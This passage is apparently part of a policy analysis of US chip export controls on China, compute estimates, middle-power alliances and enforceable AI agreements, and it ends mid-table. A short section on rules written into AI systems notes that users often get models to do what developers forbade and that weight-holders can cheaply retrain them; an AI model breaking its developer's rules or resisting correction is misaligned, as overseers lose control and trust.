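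The theory of coercion partly explains why Beijing blocked the H200. A country that expects another cutoff will pay for a substitute in advance, and China had watched the United States tighten, shelve and relax its rules within four years. But fear of a cutoff alone would be a reason to buy every available chip while developing its own. Refusing them makes sense if imports hold back the substitute, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* suggests that they do. Beijing had supported Chinese makers of chip-manufacturing equipment since 2014, yet they held only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, because Chinese chipmakers had little interest in buying from them. Beijing accepted a chip shortage now to give its own chipmakers customers.

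Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. The H200 episode is evidence against his argument, at least for China after three years of controls.

### The rule against renting

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to treat renting a chip much like buying one. BIS measures chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a yardstick, does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The new limit is 12 million:

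12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. The limit applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes further provisions that make the limit harder to avoid.

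Suppose an operator has three data centres, each renting 300 H100s to a Chinese company. Each site has a score of 4.8 million, well below the limit. If the sites pool their work, their combined score is 14.4 million and the operator needs a licence.

The limit also covers a customer from another country who is training a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers and their owners, the exporter must treat that as a sign of a violation. This resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, since foreign data centres must now collect information on Chinese customers for American suppliers.

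Export rules usually apply when goods cross a border. The US rule on remote access to advanced computing can also apply to a chip that has been running in a foreign data centre for years, if the owner starts renting too much of its capacity to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already rent out that much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions.

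Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to five more countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), even if the customer has no Chinese clients, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will move on to China from there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

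The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. This exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops advanced models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of this computing is for recommendations, much of the rented computing power will stay available. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States.

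The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, and it supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate such sales. It now says that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. A data centre operator in Malaysia that followed the earlier advice could therefore have been breaking the law for three years, in BIS's view.

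Enforcement has been thin. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds the positions. In December 2025 an officer visited a warehouse in the region to check on some Nvidia servers and, according to an indictment, saw dummy servers with stickers taken from the real ones, which had gone to China.

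Political support for strict enforcement isn't certain either. The Associated Press reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) that Huang resigned shortly before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over chip diversion. President Trump then helped him return. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either a transactional approach to China or strict enforcement.

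### How much compute China has

Nobody outside China knows how much compute it has, and Chinese officials may not know exactly either, because smuggled chips go unreported. Analysts count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed by that of an H100. The table compares three estimates. The rented amounts and the total in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Estimate | Total Chinese compute (H100-equivalents) | Share rented abroad | Amount rented abroad |
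|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third | About 1 million |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | 24% | About 1.1 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million | About a fifth | About 1.2 million |

All three estimates put the rented amount at slightly over a million H100-equivalents. The rented shares are very different because the estimates of the rest of China's compute differ. The figure of 6 million assumes that nearly all rented chips are in clusters large enough to train frontier models, because ChinaTalk gives the number of H100-equivalents only for those clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the compute in clusters of that size is rented, and this share is a better guide to how the new rule could affect model training.

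ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached its April total by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rentals, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got almost the same number. The match supports the total less than it appears to, because the second estimate depends on a guess about how heavily the chips are used.

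Smuggling is the most uncertain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By its figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million through legal imports or domestic production, so smuggled chips could make up a fifth to more than half of the AI chips in the country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips make up about 22 percent of China's compute in 2026.

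Chinese totals are in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a projection by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of 2,576.5 exaflops. If these are 16-bit operations, as is usual in such reports, that equals about 2.6 million H100s.

American policy was also inconsistent in 2026. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the 879,000 approved chips would have added nearly as much compute as China was renting abroad. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned those applications without acting on them.

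### Six months of what?

In ChinaTalk's model, the new rule adds about six months of lead, meaning that Chinese firms will reach a given amount of compute in large clusters about six months later than they would have without it. By the end of 2028, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month, so a gain of six months implies that the rule stops slightly more than half.

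A six-month delay in chips delays models by much less than six months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself put its models about 13 months ahead. That advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three months. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's forecast that total Chinese compute will rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. That is nearly one doubling in a year, so a six-month delay loses about half a doubling, or around a month and a half of progress in models.

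This is crude, because it treats every doubling as equally valuable and every lab as average. A lab that loses its only large cluster may not be able to train its next model at all. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* predicts that the conglomerates will fare better than start-ups such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, because they have stockpiled Nvidia chips and have other income. The start-ups need to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

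The most specific forecasts concern two of these start-ups. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and might slip into early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. The new rule can't explain much of a delay in a model due the same month, though some suppliers acted early. Oracle, for instance, cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after American officials raised concerns. The Moonshot forecast depends on a total cutoff, which the recommender exemption, licences or middlemen could prevent.

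### How China has responded

Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. But in June testimony, Feith cited an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. On these figures, one B300 matches 5 to 12 Huawei chips.

Two bottlenecks keep Huawei's output low. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Huawei's Chinese manufacturers are probably stuck at an older generation of chipmaking, so they can't fit as many transistors onto each chip. The other bottleneck is the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. The Chinese company CXMT now makes a type that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

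China has had more success buying the machines that make chips. Its chip firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading foreign suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*. The purchases were legal because American, Japanese and Dutch rules differ.

Smugglers have supplied China with chips that its own factories can't. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China's official figures for 2024 and 2025 recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports, a gap that suggests smuggling.

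Chinese labs can also learn from American models through distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models (CNAS 2026), but doing it with a competitor's model breaks the terms of service. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had attributed more than 16 million such exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month lead that American compute would otherwise give, which would explain why Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

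According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on banned chips in Thailand, and Moonshot denies that distillation improved the model. Most of the evidence on distillation comes from American companies that compete with Chinese labs. One of them, Anthropic, also calls for tighter chip controls in a post that sets out two scenarios for 2028.

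China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, so any sale that included TikTok's algorithm would need its approval. A similar control on Chinese AI models would deny the United States little for now, since American models are better and most Chinese labs let anyone download theirs.

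### Slower, more self-sufficient, or unaffected where it counts?

Most of the evidence that the controls have slowed China comes from inside Chinese companies. A Hindustan Times report quotes engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba who say a shortage of compute has repeatedly slowed their work over the past year. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, soon after releasing Kimi K3. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free up chips for training. A country short of compute has to choose between training better models and letting people use the ones it has, so the controls can slow automation as well as research.

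But these shortages aren't all due to the controls. They also reflect rising demand, as Chinese users consumed nearly four times as many tokens a day in June 2026 as in December 2025. American companies also have more money. Heffernan cites estimates that the largest ones will spend 764 billion dollars on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against 102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. That 7.5-fold difference accounts for a large part of the 16-fold gap in compute. The controls might account for the remaining factor of about two, or more, since Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy better chips.

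The gap between the two countries' best models hasn't clearly grown either. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average, with a low of four and a high of fourteen, and recent estimates are close to that average. Four years of controls may have achieved nothing, or they may have kept China from catching up. It's impossible to tell which from the gap alone, because American labs were adding compute and Chinese labs were learning from American models throughout.

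China's own chip industry has grown since the controls. Chinese firms' share of the domestic market for chipmaking tools rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years, to about a fifth. The bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimates 70 percent by 2030, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

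Market shares can be misleading, because the Chinese share can rise while China's total compute falls. If China used 100 units of compute, 40 of them from Chinese chips, and then lost all but 5 of the foreign units, the Chinese share would rise from 40 to 89 percent while total compute fell by more than half. Self-sufficiency threatens the American lead only if Chinese output grows fast enough to replace the lost foreign chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the controls are meant to widen the gap in compute for AI, and that judging them by the progress of China's chip industry misses this.

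Still, the controls probably did speed up China's replacement of foreign chips with its own. Beijing had wanted this for years without much success, because it meant companies accepting worse chips for the sake of national policy. Washington's restrictions gave those companies a reason to cooperate, since buying Chinese chips now protects them against the next cutoff. The controls can therefore slow China for several years but leave it less vulnerable afterwards. Whether that benefits the United States overall depends on how much AI advances in the meantime. If a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead, a few years could be enough to make the policy worthwhile.

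Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the whole debate is about the wrong thing, because Washington assumes an AI system's danger depends on the compute used to train it, while many military systems need very little. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese researchers built a dataset for training a small model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Limits on large data centres would not stop either project.

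They also think this explains the reversals in American policy. The government never defined precisely what harm it wanted to prevent, so when it approved the H200 it did not have to weigh evidence about that harm and could argue about sales and competitiveness instead. They propose judging systems by their capabilities, using regularly updated tests of military abilities.

Gupta and Reddie's argument is strong against the reasons BIS gave in 2022, because radar and electronic warfare don't always need frontier models. It is weaker for economic power, because running AI agents for millions of office workers takes far more computing power than guiding a drone, and the new rule's threshold is low enough to affect large deployments as well as training. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese labs trained strong models on chips that complied with the controls. But according to an analysis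 cited by ChinaTalk, six leading models from four Chinese labs have since shown signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the labs could only rent or smuggle. The labs probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble if compute didn't matter.

In a related objection, Chan told the House committee on China that Beijing cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in factories than about reaching AGI first. If China gains economically by using good-enough models widely, as Ding's theory of diffusion would predict, delaying its best model by a few months may not reduce its growth much.

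### What to watch in 2027

Chinese labs differ in how much they depend on rented chips, so comparing them offers a rough test of the three views, which lead to different predictions. The consultant Paul Triolo told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips.

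| | Controls slow China | Controls speed self-sufficiency | Compute is the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that rented abroad | Fall behind and stay behind | Fall behind, then recover on Chinese chips | May fall behind, with little effect on China's power |
| DeepSeek's V5 | Late or clearly weaker than American models | Competitive, and others copy the approach | Either result |
| Total Chinese compute | Well below the forecast of 8.8 million | Dips, then approaches the forecast as domestic output grows | Either result |
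| Military and industrial use of AI | Slows | Slows briefly | Continues at the same pace |

The first three rows can't test Gupta and Reddie's argument, because the argument doesn't depend on how good China's largest models are. Testing it would require direct evidence about drones, targeting and factories, and governments keep much of that evidence secret.

American companies are also making distillation harder, which complicates the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months, but the estimate combines both pressures. Kyle Chan, who gave the House testimony, told Voice of America that the two might be separated by looking at which models are delayed. Blocking distillation should first delay minor updates, because distillation mostly helps with the later stages of training. A compute shortage should delay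 flagship models, which need long initial training runs. If Moonshot keeps releasing updates on time but its next flagship is delayed, a compute shortage is the more likely cause.

This all assumes that BIS enforces the rule. If it gives most existing operators a licence by 17 February, Chinese labs will keep most of their rented compute and the comparison between labs will show little. The House committee's list of H200 approvals named the companies and the number of chips, and a similar list for the new licences would show how much compute the rule had taken away.

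## Must countries without their own frontier AI choose a side?

The United States aimed its November 2026 rule on rented chips at China, but data centre owners in Malaysia have to apply it. Most countries likewise have little say over the terms on which they use AI developed by American or Chinese companies.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries that have no developer of frontier AI (the most capable current systems) to tax or regulate. He argues that they face AI's disruption without any assurance of its benefits. A country can lose jobs to AI even if nobody there uses it, because foreign competitors do.

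Suppose a country's call centres earn 250 million dollars a year from foreign clients and pay 200 million of it in wages. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent.

| In millions of dollars | Wages | Local profits | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 50 | 70 |
| Call centres rent foreign AI for 40 and keep their prices | 20 | 190 | 44 |
| The same, but competition cuts the clients' bill to 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
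| Clients buy the AI themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, most of the savings go to the foreign clients. Keeping the customers matters more to the government here than having a domestic AI company. In the third row, such a company would add at most 12 million in tax, even if it paid out all of its 40 million in revenue as wages, compared with the 60 million lost.

The other weakness is that a foreign government can cut off access. In June 2026 Washington abruptly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, according to Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute. It later reversed the decision, but India asked for reassurance that it wouldn't happen again. Leicht pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that month that Americans had also lost access to one of the models, Fable 5, so the United States hadn't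 favoured its own firms in that case. Other governments still had no say in the decision.

### The permanent periphery

Leicht expects American developers to favour American customers more often. The developers worry about rivals copying their models, about misuse, and about running short of computing power, and serving trusted customers at home first helps with all three.

A middle power, meaning a country with an advanced economy or strategic assets but no frontier developer, may try to become self-sufficient in AI. Leicht thinks this would go wrong in stages. The government would require its agencies to buy domestic models, then protect those models from American competition. Domestic firms would then have worse AI than their foreign competitors and need protection too, so the barriers would spread. Taiwan and South Korea once protected their industries and later reopened successfully,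 but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing country that grows more slowly than the AI leaders would find reopening harder every year.

Leicht concedes that people in such a country could still live well and get richer, but he worries that the country would have little to offer the leading AI countries and little influence over them.

How much a delay harms a country depends on whether the delay grows. By the late-adoption formula, a constant six-month delay would leave a country about 3 percent poorer than the leader if automation raises growth to 8 percent, and about 7 percent poorer if it raises growth to 18 percent. These losses are modest, so Leicht's conclusion holds only if the delay lengthens, or if it matters most in fields where second-best AI is worth little, such as cyberattacks and financial trading. He accepts that a few months' lead in research matters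 little while a factory needs two years to bring a product to market.

Leicht wants middle powers to buy American AI and use it well, as he and Ball also argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). He recommends Denmark's labour policy, under which firms can dismiss workers easily and the state pays them generous temporary benefits and retrains them. This could protect workers without slowing automation much, although Leicht admits that it wouldn't compensate people whose skills lose their value for good.

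### What they can bargain with

Some of these countries control things that the leaders need, the best-known being ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips. Japan makes roughly 90 percent of two groups of materials essential to chipmaking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Gulf states have cheap energy and land for data centres, and Qatar supplies helium, which chip factories need. The Philippines and Indonesia produce most of Southeast Asia's critical minerals.

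Countries without such assets could offer sites for data centres. Leicht proposes that a country help an American company build a large one, ideally about a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the company would promise in writing that any model it sells in the United States will also be available in that country. If Washington then tried to cut the country off, the company would risk losing the data centre and would lobby against the decision. This would make a threat to cut the country off less believable than in the earlier example of coercion, where the supplier lost nothing by cutting off a customer.

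No country had such a guarantee when Leicht gave the interview. His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that companies could stop a determined government. Leicht replied that the deal protects ordinary commercial access, and that access to the most sensitive models would also require shared security standards. He prefers deals with companies because governments bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble after American negotiators brought up food safety standards. But companies can back out too. OpenAI withdrew from part of its planned investment in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

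Leicht also estimates that a joint project by allied democracies to build their own frontier model would cost 500 billion dollars over four years and need about 3 million advanced chips. The project would need American chips, and probably American coding software at first, so its members might have to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or memory. He thinks the project probably won't happen, because Britain, Japan and South Korea could lose their good terms with Washington. He expects that a six-month delay would add at least 100 billion dollars to the cost.

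### Joining, building and hedging

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies. It advises countries to concentrate on one or two parts of the supply chain, and considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent choice for many of them.

The American-led option is Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership whose founding declaration was signed by seven governments in December 2025. The signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the declaration as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

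By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. That statement is directly relevant to automation policy because its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)).

The United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January. In The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), a minister said membership would speed up American approval of Emirati investments and confirm the country as a trusted partner. But membership doesn't guarantee access to advanced chips. In November the United States began requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, a founding signatory, as it did for Malaysia, which hasn't joined.

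China proposed the alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and hosts it in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body for cooperation on AI and its governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members by November. The organisation plans to help developing countries build AI capacity, but it isn't fully operational, so its results are unknown. Russia, one of the first signatories, risked little by joining because American rules already restrict its access to advanced chips.

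India has tried building national compute. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, puts the programme's budget at 1.25 billion dollars, one four-hundredth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier project. That could still buy chips to run existing models, such as those anyone can download, and the chips would keep working if the United States stopped selling new ones. However, Lawfare warns that the best downloadable models usually lag a generation behind and that companies may stop releasing them. As well as pursuing national compute, India joined Pax Silica in February.

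Kazakhstan hedged by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it among Pax Silica's members in June, and it signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Nothing in the Pax Silica declaration forbids this. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia hedged instead by making trade deals with the United States without joining Pax Silica. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* lists all three among WAICO's first signatories.

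### Malaysia's dilemma

A country finds it harder to hedge between two sides when they want incompatible things from the same data centres. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore invested around 38 billion each. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

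Malaysia chose to comply with the American rule. Its second finance minister said so in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and the government told data centres not to serve companies on the American blacklist. Losing Chinese customers would hurt Malaysia less than losing access to American chips, and China doesn't have enough chips to replace them. The bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027, in an economy growing by about 5 percent a year.

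Compliance will still be difficult. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysia never required data centres to disclose their customers, and that the trade ministry had no details of any in China. Operators have until February to get a licence, while the government expects to present a broader data centre law to parliament in 2027.

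The rule may also change who owns and uses the data centres. Because it exempts qualifying American companies, analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift toward those companies. Malaysia may align with the United States in computing without joining an American bloc.

### Small wars and great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns the United States and China. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether other conflicts, including civil and proxy wars, deserve more attention. Their null hypothesis is that such conflicts matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe, and the alternative is that they matter at least a tenth as much.

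They test three ways in which smaller conflicts might cause a catastrophe: by making great-power war more likely, by making terrorism more harmful, and by making people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. For each, they draw up a chain of causes. For the first two, they also break the risk into factors and use earlier research and historical cases to judge whether each factor will rise or fall. Their model of direct escalation is

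Risk = N × I × E × (1 − D)

where N is the rate of smaller conflicts, I is the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, E is the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and D is the share of these that leaders defuse.

Kempkey and colleagues give no numerical estimate, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula. With two new conflicts a year, I = 0.3, E = 0.1 and D = 0.95, the risk is 0.3 percent a year. If AI lowered D to 0.90, for example because fake videos made crisis talks harder, the risk would double.

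The main objection is that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders defused real dangers, sometimes narrowly, and note that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. The Cold War record doesn't show who is right, because forty years without a great-power war would be likely at either a lower or a higher level of risk. The chance is 89 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 79 percent if it is 0.6 percent.

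They conclude that more small conflicts would probably make great-power war more likely as AI advances. AI-enabled drones make it cheaper for great powers to get involved, and autonomous weapons could hit the wrong target, though AI could also improve early warning. They are more confident that the risk would rise than about how much, and accept that the increase from proxy wars may be small. They nevertheless call the null hypothesis poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism. This goes too far, because the hypothesis is about how much smaller conflicts matter, and evidence that these conflicts raise the risk doesn't show that they raise it by much. They regard the link to losing control of AI as the most speculative.

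### Do blocs make conflict more likely?

Two of the disputes that worry Kempkey and colleagues are now between members of the rival organisations. India has joined Pax Silica and Pakistan has joined WAICO. The Philippines, whose ships confront China's in the South China Sea, joined Pax Silica in April and plans to host a 4,000-acre industrial zone under it. Membership might make the United States care more about defending the Philippines, which could deter China or draw the United States into a clash. It probably adds little to either effect, because the two countries already have a defence treaty and the Pax Silica declaration contains no military promise.

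Pax Silica hasn't prevented economic conflict among its own members. On 15 November 2026, ten of them, including India, Japan and South Korea, signed a further declaration supporting coordinated efforts against economic coercion (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Ten days later, the United States proposed new tariffs on those three countries. A bloc could protect its weaker members better if they negotiated together. Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian countries could ask for advance notice before Washington restricts a model, but doubts that they will act jointly, because those with the most minerals can get good deals alone.

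For now, both organisations are too loose to change the risk of war much, and overlapping membership probably helps limit it. Exclusive blocs would be more dangerous because each side would lose less trade by fighting the other. The American chip rules push countries towards such blocs more than Pax Silica does, because they limit whom a data centre may serve. If mines, ports and factories faced similar limits on their customers, countries such as Malaysia would have much less reason to urge restraint on both sides.

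## Can rivals make agreements about AI and computing power that last?

In the bargaining model of war, a state that is gaining power can't bind itself to honour a deal once it is stronger. So even if rivals sign an agreement about AI on fair terms, each must also expect the other to keep it years later, when one of them may have far more power or far more chips.

### Promises that cost something to break

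Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call such a threat trampling. It is harder to rule out than an ordinary broken promise, partly because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and great power may change the people who hold it.

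Their game shows why most gestures of goodwill fail. Suppose a war to stop American AI would leave the United States 20 worse off. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The government gives up something worth 15 to show good faith. A restrained government would accept this loss to avoid a war, but so would an aggressive one, which expects to come out 85 ahead. A larger sacrifice doesn't help, because the restrained government would give up at most 20 and the aggressive one as much as 120. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better, but here it would have to be at least 100.

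A public promise carries a penalty of this kind, because a country that breaks it damages its reputation. But voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to punish the deception. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to increase the penalty.

**Rules written into AI systems.** Developers publish model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave. These could require respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that the system would refuse to help trample it. A rival would have to believe that the system would reliably refuse, even though users often get AI systems to do things their developers forbade. It would also have to believe that nobody had retrained the system, which is cheap for anyone who holds the weights, and that no secret system existed without the rule. Every later system would have to keep the rule.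 Patell and Guest warn that such a permanent rule would make it harder to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

Limits built into chips could prevent AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous abilities, but a system that can't design weapons may still do general research that leads to them.

The US Congress could insist on a say before any first strike. Under current law, the president must report military action within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. But in 2011 the government argued that the 60-day limit didn't apply to its air strikes on Libya because they weren't "hostilities". One reform bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which might exclude an attack by AI systems that involves no soldiers and is over in an hour. A new law about AI-derived weapons could also backfire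 by leading rivals to think such weapons are coming.

Patell and Guest also consider an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit by breaking its promise. They think chips would suit this well. The United States could keep many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. They acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today.

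They judge that restraint would be hard to prove if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, though it might be possible with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. If rivals are unsure, several weak measures together may be enough. Suppose a rival would go to war if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled, and it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage if it had one. If the rival is certain that the advantage is coming, the measures must lower that 90 percent to 20. If it sees only a 30 percent chance of the advantage, lowering the 90 percent to 66 is enough, because 30 percent of 66 percent is just under 20.

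The reasoning is sound, but it means that restraint works best where war was already unlikely. These promises also protect only a rival's survival, so a leader could keep them all and still cut off the rival's chips or put its exporters out of business.

### A pause with a time limit

Rivals could instead agree that neither will pull ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower. The model can be used to test proposals such as Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in the audited ones.

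In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. A government that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips to cheat with, so it catches up faster. It could cheat using only the declared data centres if it could mislead the inspectors.

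Whether the pause holds depends on how much monitoring the two countries need and how much they will pay for. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers cheating per month, and w the number of months in which the other side can still respond. The chance of getting away with it is then e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay if

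3.2e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw, the level of monitoring times the number of months available to catch a cheat, to be at least 0.383, which gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.056. The countries therefore need at least 6.9 months in which to catch a cheat.

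The follower's catch-up time, which sets w, falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, even though the leader's lead has not changed.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
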